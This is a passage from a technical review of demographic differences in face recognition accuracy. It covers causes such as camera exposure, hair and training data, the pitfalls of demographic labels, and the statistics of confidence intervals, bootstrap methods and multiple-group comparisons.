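Many of these disagreements arose because people quoted an error rate without its context. Grother and colleagues had anticipated the problem and recommended that anyone reporting a group difference should describe:

- what the system is for, such as enrolling people, verifying an identity or searching a database;
- the stage at which the difference arose, for example at the camera, during a quality check, while the software was finding the face and extracting features, or in the comparison itself;
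- the type of error, such as false matches, false non-matches or failures to enrol;
- any difference in how long the process took or how hard the system was to use;
- what is known about the threshold, including whether it is fixed and what FMR it should give;
- which group had the higher failure rate, by age, sex, race, height or a combination of these;
- the consequences of an error, if known, and what people can do to correct it.

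The NIST report applied similar standards to earlier research. It discounted a study of MORPH mugshots by El Khiyari and colleagues because the study compared groups at a fixed false match rate instead of a fixed threshold, and did not disclose how it paired impostors. The algorithms it tested also had high error rates.

NIST's announcement of the report said that false positives in one-to-one matching were often 10 to 100 times higher for Asian and African American faces than for Caucasian faces, but it did not give the threshold used. That range also fits people born in Africa better than African Americans. For the Imperial algorithm on US mugshots, the ratios were 2.5 for Black men and 10 for Black women.

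## Photographs, labels and other explanations of a measured gap

NIST measured gaps between groups but did not look for their causes. A group's high error rate may have little to do with its members' faces. Since 2019, researchers have tried to distinguish between the possible explanations, often by holding one factor fixed and checking whether the gap remained.

### Lighting, camera height and old photographs

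*Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) used images from the Department of Homeland Security's 2018 test, in which 363 volunteers tried 11 commercial face camera systems. One leading commercial algorithm scored the images from every system. Because the volunteers and the algorithm stayed the same, a gap that changed from one system to another must have depended on how the systems took their photographs.

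The team fitted linear models, which in outline have the form

mated score = β₀ + β₁ × skin reflectance + β₂ × sex + β₃ × age + β₄ × eyewear + β₅ × height

Skin reflectance is the share of light that skin reflects, which is lower for darker skin. The team estimated it automatically from the volunteers' enrolment photographs, and it had the strongest effect of all the factors. Volunteers with darker skin had lower mated scores and took longer to use the systems. Reflectance predicted both the scores and the times better than self-reported race did.

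The effect of reflectance on scores varied between systems and almost disappeared with the most accurate one. This is good evidence that much of the gap came from the cameras. A researcher who had tried only one of the weaker cameras could easily have blamed the algorithm. But the study measured only scores, so it does not show how many volunteers a working system would have rejected.

The same laboratory later extended the test to other cameras and algorithms, and Sirotin (2022) reported that skin tone affected scores in 85 of 158 combinations of camera system and algorithm. The cameras also failed more often to capture a usable image of volunteers with darker skin. In an earlier talk, Sirotin (2021) reported that men had higher mated scores than women when the two photographs came from different days, but not when they came from the same day. Part of the sex gap may therefore come from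 things that change between days, such as hair or make-up.

NIST had seen underexposed dark skin in its border photographs, and it now lists two other faults that can raise one group's FNMR. Strong light can overexpose fair skin, and a camera not adjusted for height photographs very tall people from below and very short people from above. In an annex to its 2019 report, NIST notes that mugshot cameras stand about two metres from the person, which keeps this angle small. If a face is 15 cm above the lens, the angle is about 4° from two metres away but about 17° from half a metre. Grother says face recognition should work within 5° up or down, although the best current algorithms often work at much larger angles. Men are taller than women on average, so a fixed camera at close range could produce a sex gap even with an algorithm that handles all faces equally well.

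The time between two photographs can have a similar effect. Suppose that, in both group A and group B, the FNMR is 0.2% when the photographs are a year apart and 2% when they are ten years apart. In group A, 90% of the mated pairs are a year apart and the rest are ten years apart. In group B, half are a year apart and half are ten. The measured FNMR is 0.38% for group A and 1.1% for group B, nearly three times as high, although the two groups have the same FNMR at each interval.

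Age also affects the measured gap, because teenagers' faces change quickly. In a search test with a gallery of 1.6 million, Grother found that Clearview AI's 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the stored photograph was ten years old and showed the person in their early teens. Among adults, men were easier to recognise than women. The direction of a sex gap in missed matches can therefore depend on the ages of the people tested.

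Some gaps arise before the software compares any faces. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues traced group differences in systems in use to the component that finds the face in the image (*Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, 2025).

### False matches in good portraits

Better photographs should shrink these gaps in FNMR, but they do not remove the gaps in FMR. A dark or tilted photograph hides details that two images of one person would otherwise share, so the mated score falls. Two different people share few such details. According to NIST, false matches come mainly from similar facial anatomy and occur even in pristine images. A group may have more false matches if the algorithm's training data contained too few of its members.

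Grother (2021) listed overexposure as a cause of some false matches, and he showed in a 2026 talk that very small images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high similarity scores for photographs of different people. Turning the head to the side raised both the false match rate and the false non-match rate.

Photographic exposure could also contribute to a racial gap. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) reports that the brightness of the face region differed between African-American and Caucasian images, and to a lesser degree between men and women. Non-mated pairs had a higher FMR if both images were underexposed or both were overexposed. If one group's photographs are often too dark, non-mated pairs matched by race are more likely to contain two dark images in that group, which can raise that group's measured FMR.

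### Skin tone, face shape and hair

Kevin Bowyer's group at the University of Notre Dame and its collaborators at the Florida Institute of Technology tested several common explanations of the race and sex gaps. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* collects the results.

To test the effect of skin tone, Krishnapriya and colleagues used only African-American men from MORPH to hold race and sex constant. For each of two networks, they compared non-mated pairs that scored just above the threshold for an FMR of 1 in 10,000 with pairs from the middle of the score distribution. Three observers rated the skin tone in each image from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). If darker skin caused false matches, the high-scoring pairs should have contained more dark faces, but the ratings were nearly the same for both sets. The two sets were also similar in a second experiment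 with colour correction, six observers and an automatic measure of skin tone.

This is fair evidence against skin tone as a direct cause of false matches, but almost none of the men had a rating of I or II, so the test mostly compared dark skin with darker skin. The result does not conflict with the finding of Cook and colleagues, who studied mated scores.

The group then asked whether the size and shape of men's and women's faces explained the sex gap. They measured the width and height of each face in 3D scans of 583 women and 480 men. Wider faces did no better than narrower ones of the same sex. The gap in non-mated scores did not change when they made the variation in face height nearly equal for the two sexes, or when they matched men and women on the ratio of width to height.

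Hair made a large difference to the gap in FNMR between women and men. Albiero and colleagues used software to separate the face from hair, neck and background in each image. In MORPH, the face filled 25% to 45% of most women's images and 45% to 70% of most men's. Women's hair more often covered the ears and the sides of the face, and their faces were smaller on average. The researchers masked the outer part of every image and paired each woman's image with the man's image that had the most similar visible area. The gap then disappeared or slightly reversed for African Americans and Caucasians, and shrank for a set of Asian celebrities.

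Visible face area is the only explanation of the sex gap that held up in these tests, and it explains only false non-matches. It is consistent with NIST's finding that women did not have the higher FNMR in every country, since hairstyles vary between countries. The experiment identified a cause but is not a remedy, because it made the groups equal partly by hiding more of the men's faces.

Women still had a higher FMR after this change. To find out why, Albiero and colleagues grouped faces by the similarity of their ArcFace feature vectors, and women's vectors formed groups sooner than men's. They concluded that women's faces are inherently more alike. But the vectors come from the same network that produced the false matches. The result shows that ArcFace places women closer together, which is almost the same as giving them higher non-mated scores. It does not show whether the faces themselves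 are more alike or the network learned to represent them that way.

### Balanced training data

ArcFace's usual training data contains far more men than women, so one possible remedy is to train on equal numbers. Albiero and colleagues trained networks from scratch on datasets that each had about 22,500 people and 1.9 million images but different shares of women. The table shows the FNMR on MORPH at an FMR of 0.001%.

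| Women in training set | Caucasian women | Caucasian men | African-American women | African-American men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.06% | 0.50% | 2.12% | 0.19% |
| 25% | 3.49% | 0.79% | 1.42% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 2.55% | 0.76% | 1.56% | 0.28% |
| 75% | 2.43% | 1.41% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| 100% | 2.29% | 9.09% | 1.65% | 5.21% |

The make-up of the training set clearly matters, since a network trained on no men does very badly on men. But even when the training set was 50% women, the FNMR for Caucasian women was more than three times that for Caucasian men. The gap was smallest with 75% women, mainly because men's error rate had roughly doubled.

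Training on more people helped more than balancing the sexes. When the researchers trained on every woman in the collection and an equal number of men, the FNMR for Caucasian women was 0.91%. Adding the remaining 37,000 men lowered it to 0.61%, although the number of women had not changed. With an older training method, however, the balanced set was better for both sexes.

Results for race are similar. The network that separated African-American faces slightly better than Caucasian ones in the 2019 MORPH study was trained on five or six Caucasian images for every African-American one, according to *Report indicates facial biometric accuracy improving but image quality could help further*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update. Kotwal and Marcel describe work by Gwilliam and colleagues in which training sets skewed towards African faces reduced racial gaps more than balanced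 sets did. They conclude that severe imbalance contributes to gaps and that balance helps somewhat but does not remove them. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), a follow-up study of brightness, also notes that equal numbers of people or images do not seem to balance accuracy effectively.

Training data could still be a cause of gaps in FMR, such as the large gaps NIST found between regions. The experiments on sex measured missed matches, and they changed the number of faces without controlling what the photographs were like.

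### Who decides which group a person is in

Testers also need to know who belongs to each group, and they have several imperfect ways to find out.

| Label | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported race | The person's own answer | Covers a wide range of skin tones |
| Race in an official record | The person's answer or an official's judgement | Testers may not know which |
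| Country of birth | An entry in a passport or application | Poor guide to ancestry where many families are immigrants |
| Fitzpatrick type | How skin burns and tans, in six types | Needs a trained examiner and the person present |
| Monk scale | Visible skin tone, in ten shades | Depends on the lighting if someone judges it from a photograph |
| Instrument reading | The colour of the skin itself | Needs the person present |
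| Software label | A guess from a photograph | Varies with the photograph and the group |

Grouping people by race can give different results from grouping them by skin tone. Cook's laboratory later measured volunteers' skin with a calibrated colour meter. Most people's skin had a lightness between about 23 and 66, according to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*. People who described themselves as white tended to have values of 50 or more, but so did many who described themselves as Black. A gap between racial groups is therefore only a rough indication of how a camera handles dark skin.

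Lighting also affects skin tone ratings made from photographs. Fitzpatrick types describe how skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns, to type VI, which never does. Many face researchers, including Buolamwini and Gebru in *Gender Shades*, have assigned types from pictures instead. Howard and colleagues conclude in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021) that uncontrolled images do not provide an appropriate measure of skin tone. Krishnapriya and colleagues used software to rate 150 MORPH photographs of one African-American person. Most ratings were type I to III, because bright light had bleached parts of the face. After they corrected the colours, most were between III and V.

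Large collections of web images often have no demographic labels, so researchers use software to guess them. Fournier-Montgieux, Le Borgne and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Reproducible Demographic Inference for Fairness in Face Analysis*, worked out how wrong guesses change a measured gap. If the test is large, the error rate measured for the people whom the software labels as group g is

m_g = Σ π_a c_ag p_a / Σ π_a c_ag

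where both sums run over all the true groups a. Here π_a is the share of people who are truly in group a, c_ag is the chance that the software labels a member of group a as g, and p_a is the true error rate of group a. The measured rate is an average of the true rates of everyone who received the label.

FairFace, a widely used labelling program, is 88% accurate on the four ethnic groups of the Racial Faces in the Wild benchmark (RFW). If a labeller is 88% accurate for each of two equally large groups with true FNMRs of 3% and 1%, the measured rates are 2.76% and 1.24%, so labelling errors reduce the ratio from 3 to 2.2. If the first group makes up only a tenth of the people, more than half of those given its label belong to the other group, and the ratio falls to 1.8.

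If the labels are wrong at random, they can only shrink a gap between two groups. The formula relies on this assumption. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues state the condition that, within a true group, a wrong label must be unrelated to whether the face software makes an error. But a bad photograph could cause both the wrong label and the error. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have a true FNMR of 1%. In each group, 1,000 people have dark photographs, with an FNMR of 5.5%, and the other 9,000 have an FNMR of 0.5%. If the labeller wrongly moves half of the lighter-skinned people with dark photographs into the darker-skinned group, the measured FNMR is 1.21% for "darker" people and 0.76% for "lighter" people, even though the true rates are equal.

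This worry is realistic, because Qiu and colleagues found in 2021 that people whom a gender classifier had misjudged in at least one photograph also had lower mated scores. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues obtained more accurate labels by training a small classifier on the features of an existing face recognition network. More accurate labels reduce dilution, but if the network under test is similar to the one that supplied the features, it may fail on the same photographs as the classifier.

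The team also showed how to correct measured rates when the labeller's error rates are known. The correction makes the estimate more variable, especially when the labeller often confuses the groups, and it needs a sample with trustworthy labels.

### Equal headcounts and unequal photographs

Researchers have tried to make comparisons fair by collecting equal numbers of people from each group. RFW and Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) are test sets of this kind, and BUPT is a similar collection for training. BFW has 800 people with 25 images each, divided equally between men and women and among Asian, Black, Indian and White faces. The images in RFW and BFW come from the web and mostly show celebrities. Equal numbers stop a large group from dominating the average, but one group's pictures may still be darker, smaller or more often in profile. Kotwal and Marcel cite Wu and Bowyer, who argued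 that a balanced set must also account for brightness and head pose.

Synthetic faces seem to avoid the problem of photographs that differ between groups, because researchers can generate every group under the same conditions. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, Geradts (2026) of the Netherlands Forensic Institute generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and showed each in a passport photograph, everyday scenes, and simulated security camera stills and video. Geradts tested a commercial system used in forensic work and seven open-source recognisers.

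The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On security camera images and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average FMR, and European faces had almost no false matches. Before testing, Geradts had deleted artificial people whose passport photographs looked too similar to someone else's. This removed the pairs most likely to match falsely, so the passport result does not contradict NIST's finding of large gaps in good portraits.

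A forensic laboratory reports a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a score is if the two images show the same person than if they show different people. Geradts converted scores to likelihood ratios with one formula for everyone. Relative to the average group, this overstated the evidence for Indonesian faces by a factor of about 2 and understated it for Northern European faces by a factor of about 2.5. Image quality explained little of the group effect, since a statistical correction for quality, sex, age and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on non-mated scores only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations.

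The image generator introduced bias by producing less varied faces for some groups. Of the West African candidates, 70% were near-copies of someone else, compared with 26% of the Northern European ones. With a second generator, the differences in likelihood ratios were about half as large. Geradts concluded that synthetic faces can show the direction of a gap but not its size.

Tests on real faces also left the size of the gap uncertain. Geradts ran six open-source recognisers on BFW and RFW and set each threshold to give an overall FMR of 1 in 1,000. The table gives each group's FMR as a multiple of the average.

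| Group | BFW | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 1.70 | 1.14 |
| Asian | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| Black or African | 0.72 | 1.63 |
| White or Caucasian | 0.17 | 0.13 |

White faces had by far the fewest false matches in both sets, but Black faces did better than average in BFW and worst in RFW. BFW's images are small crops, while RFW's are of good quality. Geradts also matched impostors on sex and race in BFW but only on ethnic group in RFW. Either difference, or the choice of people, could have changed the order of the groups, so a ranking from one balanced set may not hold for another.

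### One person under two names

A test set can also contain the same person under two identities. The tester then counts two photos of that person as a non-mated pair and records a false match when the algorithm correctly gives them a high score. Grother gives such duplicates, along with twins and siblings, as reasons for high non-mated scores in a search test with 12 million mugshots.

A few duplicates can greatly inflate the measured FMR at a strict threshold. A group of 1,000 photographs, each under a different name, has 499,500 non-mated pairs. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, about five of them will match falsely. If five other pairs show one person under two names, the count rises to about ten and the measured FMR doubles. Another group with the same true FMR and clean records would then appear to have half the FMR. At an FMR of 1 in 100, the same five errors would add only about 0.1% to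 the roughly 5,000 real false matches.

Albiero and colleagues removed twins and mislabelled or duplicate images from MORPH before they tested it. FairFace, the image collection used to train the labelling program, has no identity labels, so nobody can check it the same way.

Geradts used 65,351 adult faces from FairFace. He excluded pairs of photographs with a similarity of 0.75 or more as likely duplicates and treated all other pairs as different people. The commercial system's FMR was 8.7 times higher for Indian faces, the highest group, than for White faces, the lowest. When he raised the cut-off to 0.80, which excluded fewer pairs, the ratio between the highest and lowest groups rose to 15.7.

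Both calculations used the same photographs and the same system. If the pairs between the two cut-offs show one person twice, the ratio of 15.7 is too high. If they show different people who look alike, a test of false matches should include them, and 8.7 is too low. A set with known identities could help settle the question, but Geradts did not run the commercial system on BFW or RFW.

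## How many people and pairs a group comparison needs

Even with matched pairs, a shared threshold and reliable labels, a measured gap depends partly on which people and photographs are in the test. Conti and Clémençon (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring*, split the MORPH mugshots into two halves that contained the same people and ran the same networks on both. ArcFace had a lower FNMR than CosFace at every FMR they plotted on one half, but CosFace had the lower FNMR on the other. If a different selection of photographs can reverse the order of two algorithms, it can also create or reverse a gap between two groups.

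### Rare errors and the rule of three

Suppose a test of N independent non-mated pairs produces no false matches. The true FMR, p, could still be above zero, since the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^N. To find the highest FMR that is reasonably consistent with the result, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/N

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. A tester who finds no false matches in 10,000 comparisons can be 95% confident only that the FMR is below 3 in 10,000.

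To support a claim that the FMR is below one in a million, a tester needs three million independent comparisons with no false matches. Even a good algorithm with a true FMR of one in two million will often fail this test, because in three million comparisons it produces 1.5 false matches on average and has only a 22% chance of producing none.

Finding zero false matches gives only an upper limit on a group's false match rate (FMR), but comparing two groups requires an estimate for each. When errors are rare and independent, the standard deviation of their number is about the square root of the expected number. If a tester expects 30 false matches, the standard deviation is 5.5 and the count will usually fall between 19 and 41, so the measured FMR could be more than a third too high or too low. At an FMR of one in a million, 30 expected false matches require 30 million comparisons per group.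 Measuring the rate to within 10% requires about 384 expected false matches, or 384 million comparisons per group.

### Telling two error rates apart

False non-matches are more common than false matches, but each person provides only a few mated pairs. Godbole, Grosz and colleagues (2022), in *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition*, considered a system that accepts 99.5% of men's mated pairs and 99.2% of women's. To decide whether such a gap could be due to chance, they used a standard test statistic:

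z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the measured rates in the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of independent mated pairs, and p is the rate for both groups combined. If the true rates are equal, z will fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. Such a result is called "statistically significant" at the 5% level.

Before collecting any data, a tester can work out how many people the comparison needs. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a gap that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. With one mated pair per person and two groups of equal size, the number of people per group is

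n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are now the true rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For FNMRs of 1% and 2%, n is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per group. The tester would then expect 23 errors in one group and 46 in the other.

| True FNMRs | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
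| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.5% and 0.8% | 11,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

If both groups' error rates fall tenfold, detecting a twofold gap between them takes about ten times as many people. Gaps in FNMR between groups have therefore become harder to measure as algorithms have improved. The 363 volunteers in the Department of Homeland Security's 2018 test, divided into two equal groups, would have been slightly too few to tell an error rate of 10% from one of 20%. Cook and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing average scores, which takes fewer people than comparing error rates.

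Using more photographs of each person narrows the margin of error, but Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) found little gain beyond 10 to 15 per person. In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, they used MORPH to estimate the margin for tests of different sizes. With ten photographs per person and G people, the margin around the measured FNMR is roughly ±√(FNMR / 10G). For 1,000 people, that is 0.1 percentage points when the FNMR is 1%, but as large as the FNMR itself when the FNMR is 1 in 10,000.

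### Many pairs, few people

Repeated attempts by one person add less information than attempts by new people, because a face that is difficult once is likely to be difficult again. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. If n people make m attempts each, the variance of the measured FNMR is

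Var = FNMR × (1 − FNMR) / (n × m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, each attempt counts as an independent one. If ρ is 1, all of a person's attempts succeed or fail together, so more attempts per person add no information. With 1,000 people, ten attempts each and a ρ of 0.2, the term in square brackets is 2.8, so the 10,000 attempts give about as much information as 3,600 independent ones.

Schuckers and colleagues ran simulations with values of ρ from 0.05 to 0.45, chosen to cover estimates from real biometric data. The Colorado State study of the Face Recognition Grand Challenge had about 45,000 mated pairs per algorithm from 351 people. Those pairs would carry as much information as about 6,100 independent pairs if ρ were 0.05, and about 770 if ρ were 0.45.

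Non-mated pairs create a larger problem. A test with one photograph each of 1,000 people has 499,500 non-mated pairs, but only 1,000 independent people. Each person appears in 999 pairs, so someone whose face the algorithm tends to confuse with others may cause dozens of false matches. Another sample of 1,000 people might not include anyone like that.

Ordinary binomial intervals treat the 499,500 outcomes as if they came from 499,500 unconnected pairs, which makes them too narrow. Fogliato and colleagues give the correct variance for G people:

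Var(FMR) = 2/[G(G − 1)] × Var(Y₁₂) + 4(G − 2)/[G(G − 1)] × Cov(Y₁₂, Y₁₃)

With one photograph per person, Y₁₂ is 1 if persons 1 and 2 falsely match and 0 if they do not. The first term is the binomial variance. The second comes from pairs that share a person, such as 1 with 2 and 1 with 3. If r is the correlation between two such pairs, the formula becomes

Var(FMR) = binomial variance × [1 + 2(G − 2)r]

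For 1,000 people, even an r of 0.01 makes the term in square brackets about 21, so the 499,500 comparisons give only as much precision as about 24,000 independent ones. At an FMR of 0.1%, the binomial formula gives a margin of error of 0.009 percentage points, while the correct margin is 0.04 points, or 4.6 times as wide.

The term in square brackets grows with the number of people, so the binomial interval becomes more misleading as the test gets larger. Fogliato and colleagues found in simulations that the interval contained the true FMR less often as they added people. They also found that the covariance was smaller relative to the variance when the FMR was low, so the interval is usually most misleading at loose thresholds, where the FMR is higher.

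At strict thresholds, a test may produce too few errors to show how strong the dependence is. A sample of 1,000 people can form only 500 pairs with nobody in common. If the test produces no false matches, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.6% for those 500 pairs, or 0.0006% if all 499,500 possible pairs are treated as independent. Where the correct limit falls between these depends on r, which a tester can't estimate without any false matches. To support an FMR below one in a million using only pairs with nobody in common, a tester would need six million people.

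Several photographs per person can make a small test look very large. Balanced Faces in the Wild has 100 people for each combination of sex and race, with 25 images of each person. One such group gives about 3.1 million non-mated image pairs, but its 100 people form only 50 pairs with nobody in common, so the group may be too small to support an FMR of one in a million.

### Resampling people

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new sample, with replacement, from the data. If a tester draws from the list of 499,500 pairs, the bootstrap wrongly treats the pairs as independent, as the binomial formula does. Drawing people instead solves this problem.

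In each round, the tester draws 1,000 people with replacement from the original 1,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the FMR from the pairs among the people drawn. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If a few people cause most of the false matches, the FMR will vary between rounds depending on how often those people are drawn.

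Fogliato and colleagues compared four versions of this idea:

- The vertex bootstrap works as just described. When a round contains the same person twice, it uses the overall FMR in place of a comparison of that person with themselves.
- The double-or-nothing bootstrap gives each person a weight of 0 or 2 at random, and gives each pair the product of its two people's weights.
- The subsets bootstrap, an older method common in face recognition research, draws people but keeps each one's comparisons with everyone in the original sample.
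- The two-level bootstrap draws people in the same way as the subsets bootstrap, then also resamples the individual comparisons.

The subsets bootstrap varies only one of the two people in each pair. According to the formulas that Fogliato and colleagues derived, it captures only about a quarter of the covariance term. In a large test, this makes the interval about half as wide as it should be, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true FMR only about 67% of the time. The subsets bootstrap does not have this problem for FNMR, because each pair involves only one person.

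They also tested an interval that needs no resampling. The Wilson interval is a standard formula for a proportion that works better than simpler ones when errors are rare. Fogliato and colleagues replaced the number of comparisons with an effective number, N*:

N* = FMR × (1 − FMR) / Var(FMR)

Var(FMR) comes from the formula that includes the covariance. The minimum for N* is half the number of people, which is the most pairs that can be formed without using anyone twice. With 1,000 people and no false matches, N* is 500 and the upper limit is 0.76%. A bootstrap can't give a sensible limit in that case, because every resample also has no false matches, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

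### How often the intervals contain the true rate

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true rate. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage. To measure coverage, researchers generate many artificial datasets with a known error rate, calculate the interval for each and count how often it contains that rate.

Fogliato and colleagues did this with 50 artificial people who had five images each. The table shows what they found for FMR.

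| Interval | True FMR of 1% | True FMR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary binomial (Wilson) | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Wilson with effective number | About right | About right |
| Subsets bootstrap | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Two-level bootstrap | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Vertex bootstrap | About right | Too wide |
| Double-or-nothing bootstrap | About right | Too wide |

In an example where two algorithms both had a true FMR of 10%, the overly narrow intervals in the table would have led a tester to conclude that one algorithm was worse than the other.

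At still lower error rates, the bootstrap intervals became too narrow instead. With 50 people and a true FNMR of 0.1%, many samples contained no errors, so the intervals often shrank to zero and missed the true rate. Only the adjusted Wilson interval was reliable across the artificial data.

It did less well on real photographs. Fogliato and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 people from MORPH, and at an FNMR of 1%, all the intervals they tried there contained the true rate too rarely. One possible reason is that mugshots taken on the same day share a camera and lighting, so errors on different people are also related. None of the methods accounts for this, which could affect a group comparison if most of one group's photographs came from a few police stations.

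Conti and Clémençon resampled photographs from each person's own set. This distorts only the mated scores, because a photograph drawn twice in the same resample forms a mated pair with itself, which always gets a perfect score. With ten photographs per person, one in ten resampled mated pairs is a photograph paired with itself, so the resampled FNMR is about 10% too low. Their "recentred" bootstrap calculates this shift and removes it.

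They tested both versions on 200 artificial data sets, each with 1,000 people and ten images per person. The table gives the coverage of the intervals for FNMR at an FMR of 10%.

| Stated coverage | Uncorrected bootstrap | Recentred bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 92% |
| 80% | 45% | 83% |
| 50% | 28% | 48% |

They had chosen an FMR at which the uncorrected method had some chance of working. At an FMR of 1 in 100,000, the uncorrected method had zero coverage at every stated confidence level, while the recentred bootstrap had 96% coverage at a stated level of 95%.

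All 200 data sets contained new images of the same 1,000 artificial people. The results therefore show how well the recentred interval allows for a different set of images, but not for a different set of people. A comparison of an algorithm's accuracy on two populations needs to allow for both, so the tester should resample people as well.

Methods for computing intervals still vary. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) resamples people 2,000 times and recalculates the threshold each time, which matters when the tester set the threshold on the same data. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) uses a simpler percentile bootstrap and acknowledges that resampling pairs can understate the variance.

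Godbole and colleagues' "bootstrap fairness test" has a different problem. They draw m resamples from each group, calculate the variance of the resampled match rates and divide it by m, as if each resample were a new observation. But that variance already measures the uncertainty of the group's rate. Suppose each group's rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points and the measured gap is 0.1 points. The correct test statistic is about 0.35, far from significant. With 1,000 resamples, their formula gives about 11. Testers can draw as many resamples as they like, and with enough of them the formula would make almost any gap significant.

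### Chance gaps among fifty groups

The methods so far concern one or two groups, but testers often compare many. Five regions, five age bands and two sexes make 50 groups. Suppose an algorithm has the same true FMR for all of them, and the test is large enough to produce about 30 false matches in each. The standard deviation of each count is √30, or about 5.5. Among 50 independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest and lowest are on average about 2.25 standard deviations from the mean. The worst group would therefore have about 42 false matches and the best about 18, a ratio of about 2.4, even though their true FMRs are equal.

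| Expected false matches per group | Worst-to-best ratio by chance, 50 groups |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.15 |

These figures assume independent comparisons. If pairs that share a person are correlated enough to double the variance, the ratio for 30 expected false matches rises from 2.4 to about 3.8. Any summary measure based on the worst-to-best ratio has the same problem.

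Chance on this scale can't explain the 10-fold to more than 100-fold gaps that NIST found between regions with millions of comparisons, but it could easily explain a twofold gap between the best and worst of many small groups. Getting 30 false matches in each of the 50 groups at an FMR of one in a million would take about 7,750 people per group, or nearly 390,000 in total. Few organisations other than governments have collections of that size with demographic labels.

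A tester can also make a chance gap look significant by choosing which groups to compare after seeing the results. If the tester applies an ordinary two-group test to the groups with 42 and 18 false matches, the probability of so large a difference by chance is about 0.002. That figure would be correct if the tester had picked the two groups in advance, but not if they were picked for having the most and fewest false matches out of 50 groups.

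The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. If a tester compares each of 50 groups with a fixed benchmark at the 5% level, and the groups do not differ, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. Comparing every group with every other takes 1,225 tests and would produce about 61 false alarms on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests has to be significant at the 0.1% level. The tester then needs about 5,000 people in each group, instead of 2,300, to tell an FNMR of 1% from 2% with 80% power.

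### A single margin for all groups

Schuckers and colleagues proposed two methods in 2022 that take all the groups into account at once. One is a bootstrap test that gives a single probability for the hypothesis that every group has the same FNMR. It can show that at least one group differs, but not which. The other, meant for readers without statistical training, gives one margin of error for all the groups. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, used a version of it in a US government study. The original method has five steps:

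1. Calculate the FNMR for everyone and for each group.
2. Within each group, draw people with replacement, keeping all of each person's attempts together, and recalculate the group's FNMR. Then subtract the group's original FNMR and add the overall one, so that the resampled rates vary around the same value for every group.
3. Record the largest difference, in either direction, between any group's resampled rate and the overall rate.
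4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 more than 500 times.
5. Take a high percentile of the recorded differences as the margin, M. Any group whose measured FNMR lies more than M above or below the overall FNMR counts as different.

The largest difference grows with the number of groups, so the margin automatically accounts for multiple comparisons. In simulations, the number of people per group affected the margin most, followed by the overall FNMR, the number of attempts per person and the correlation between a person's attempts. Beyond ten groups, the margin grew more slowly with each added group.

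For a stated level of 95%, Schuckers and colleagues use the 97.5th percentile, as for a two-sided interval. But step 3 already counts differences in both directions, so the 95th percentile would limit the family-wise error rate to about 5%. Their margin is therefore somewhat wider than necessary, and the test will miss some real gaps.

Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, extended the method to people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women over 45. They draw people from the whole sample and keep each person's labels. They also offer a ratio-based version, in which a group counts as different if its FNMR is more than R times the average or less than the average divided by R.

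The table shows the average margins in their simulations for a stated level of 95%. The true FNMR was 2.5%, each person made ten attempts, and the labels covered three characteristics with three, four and six categories.

| People in the test | Margin, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3.5 | 558 |
| 800 | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| 1,200 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

With 400 people, the margin is larger than the FNMR, so even a group with no errors would fall within the margin. The ratio is useless at that size because some categories have very few errors, and dividing by a rate close to zero gives enormous values.

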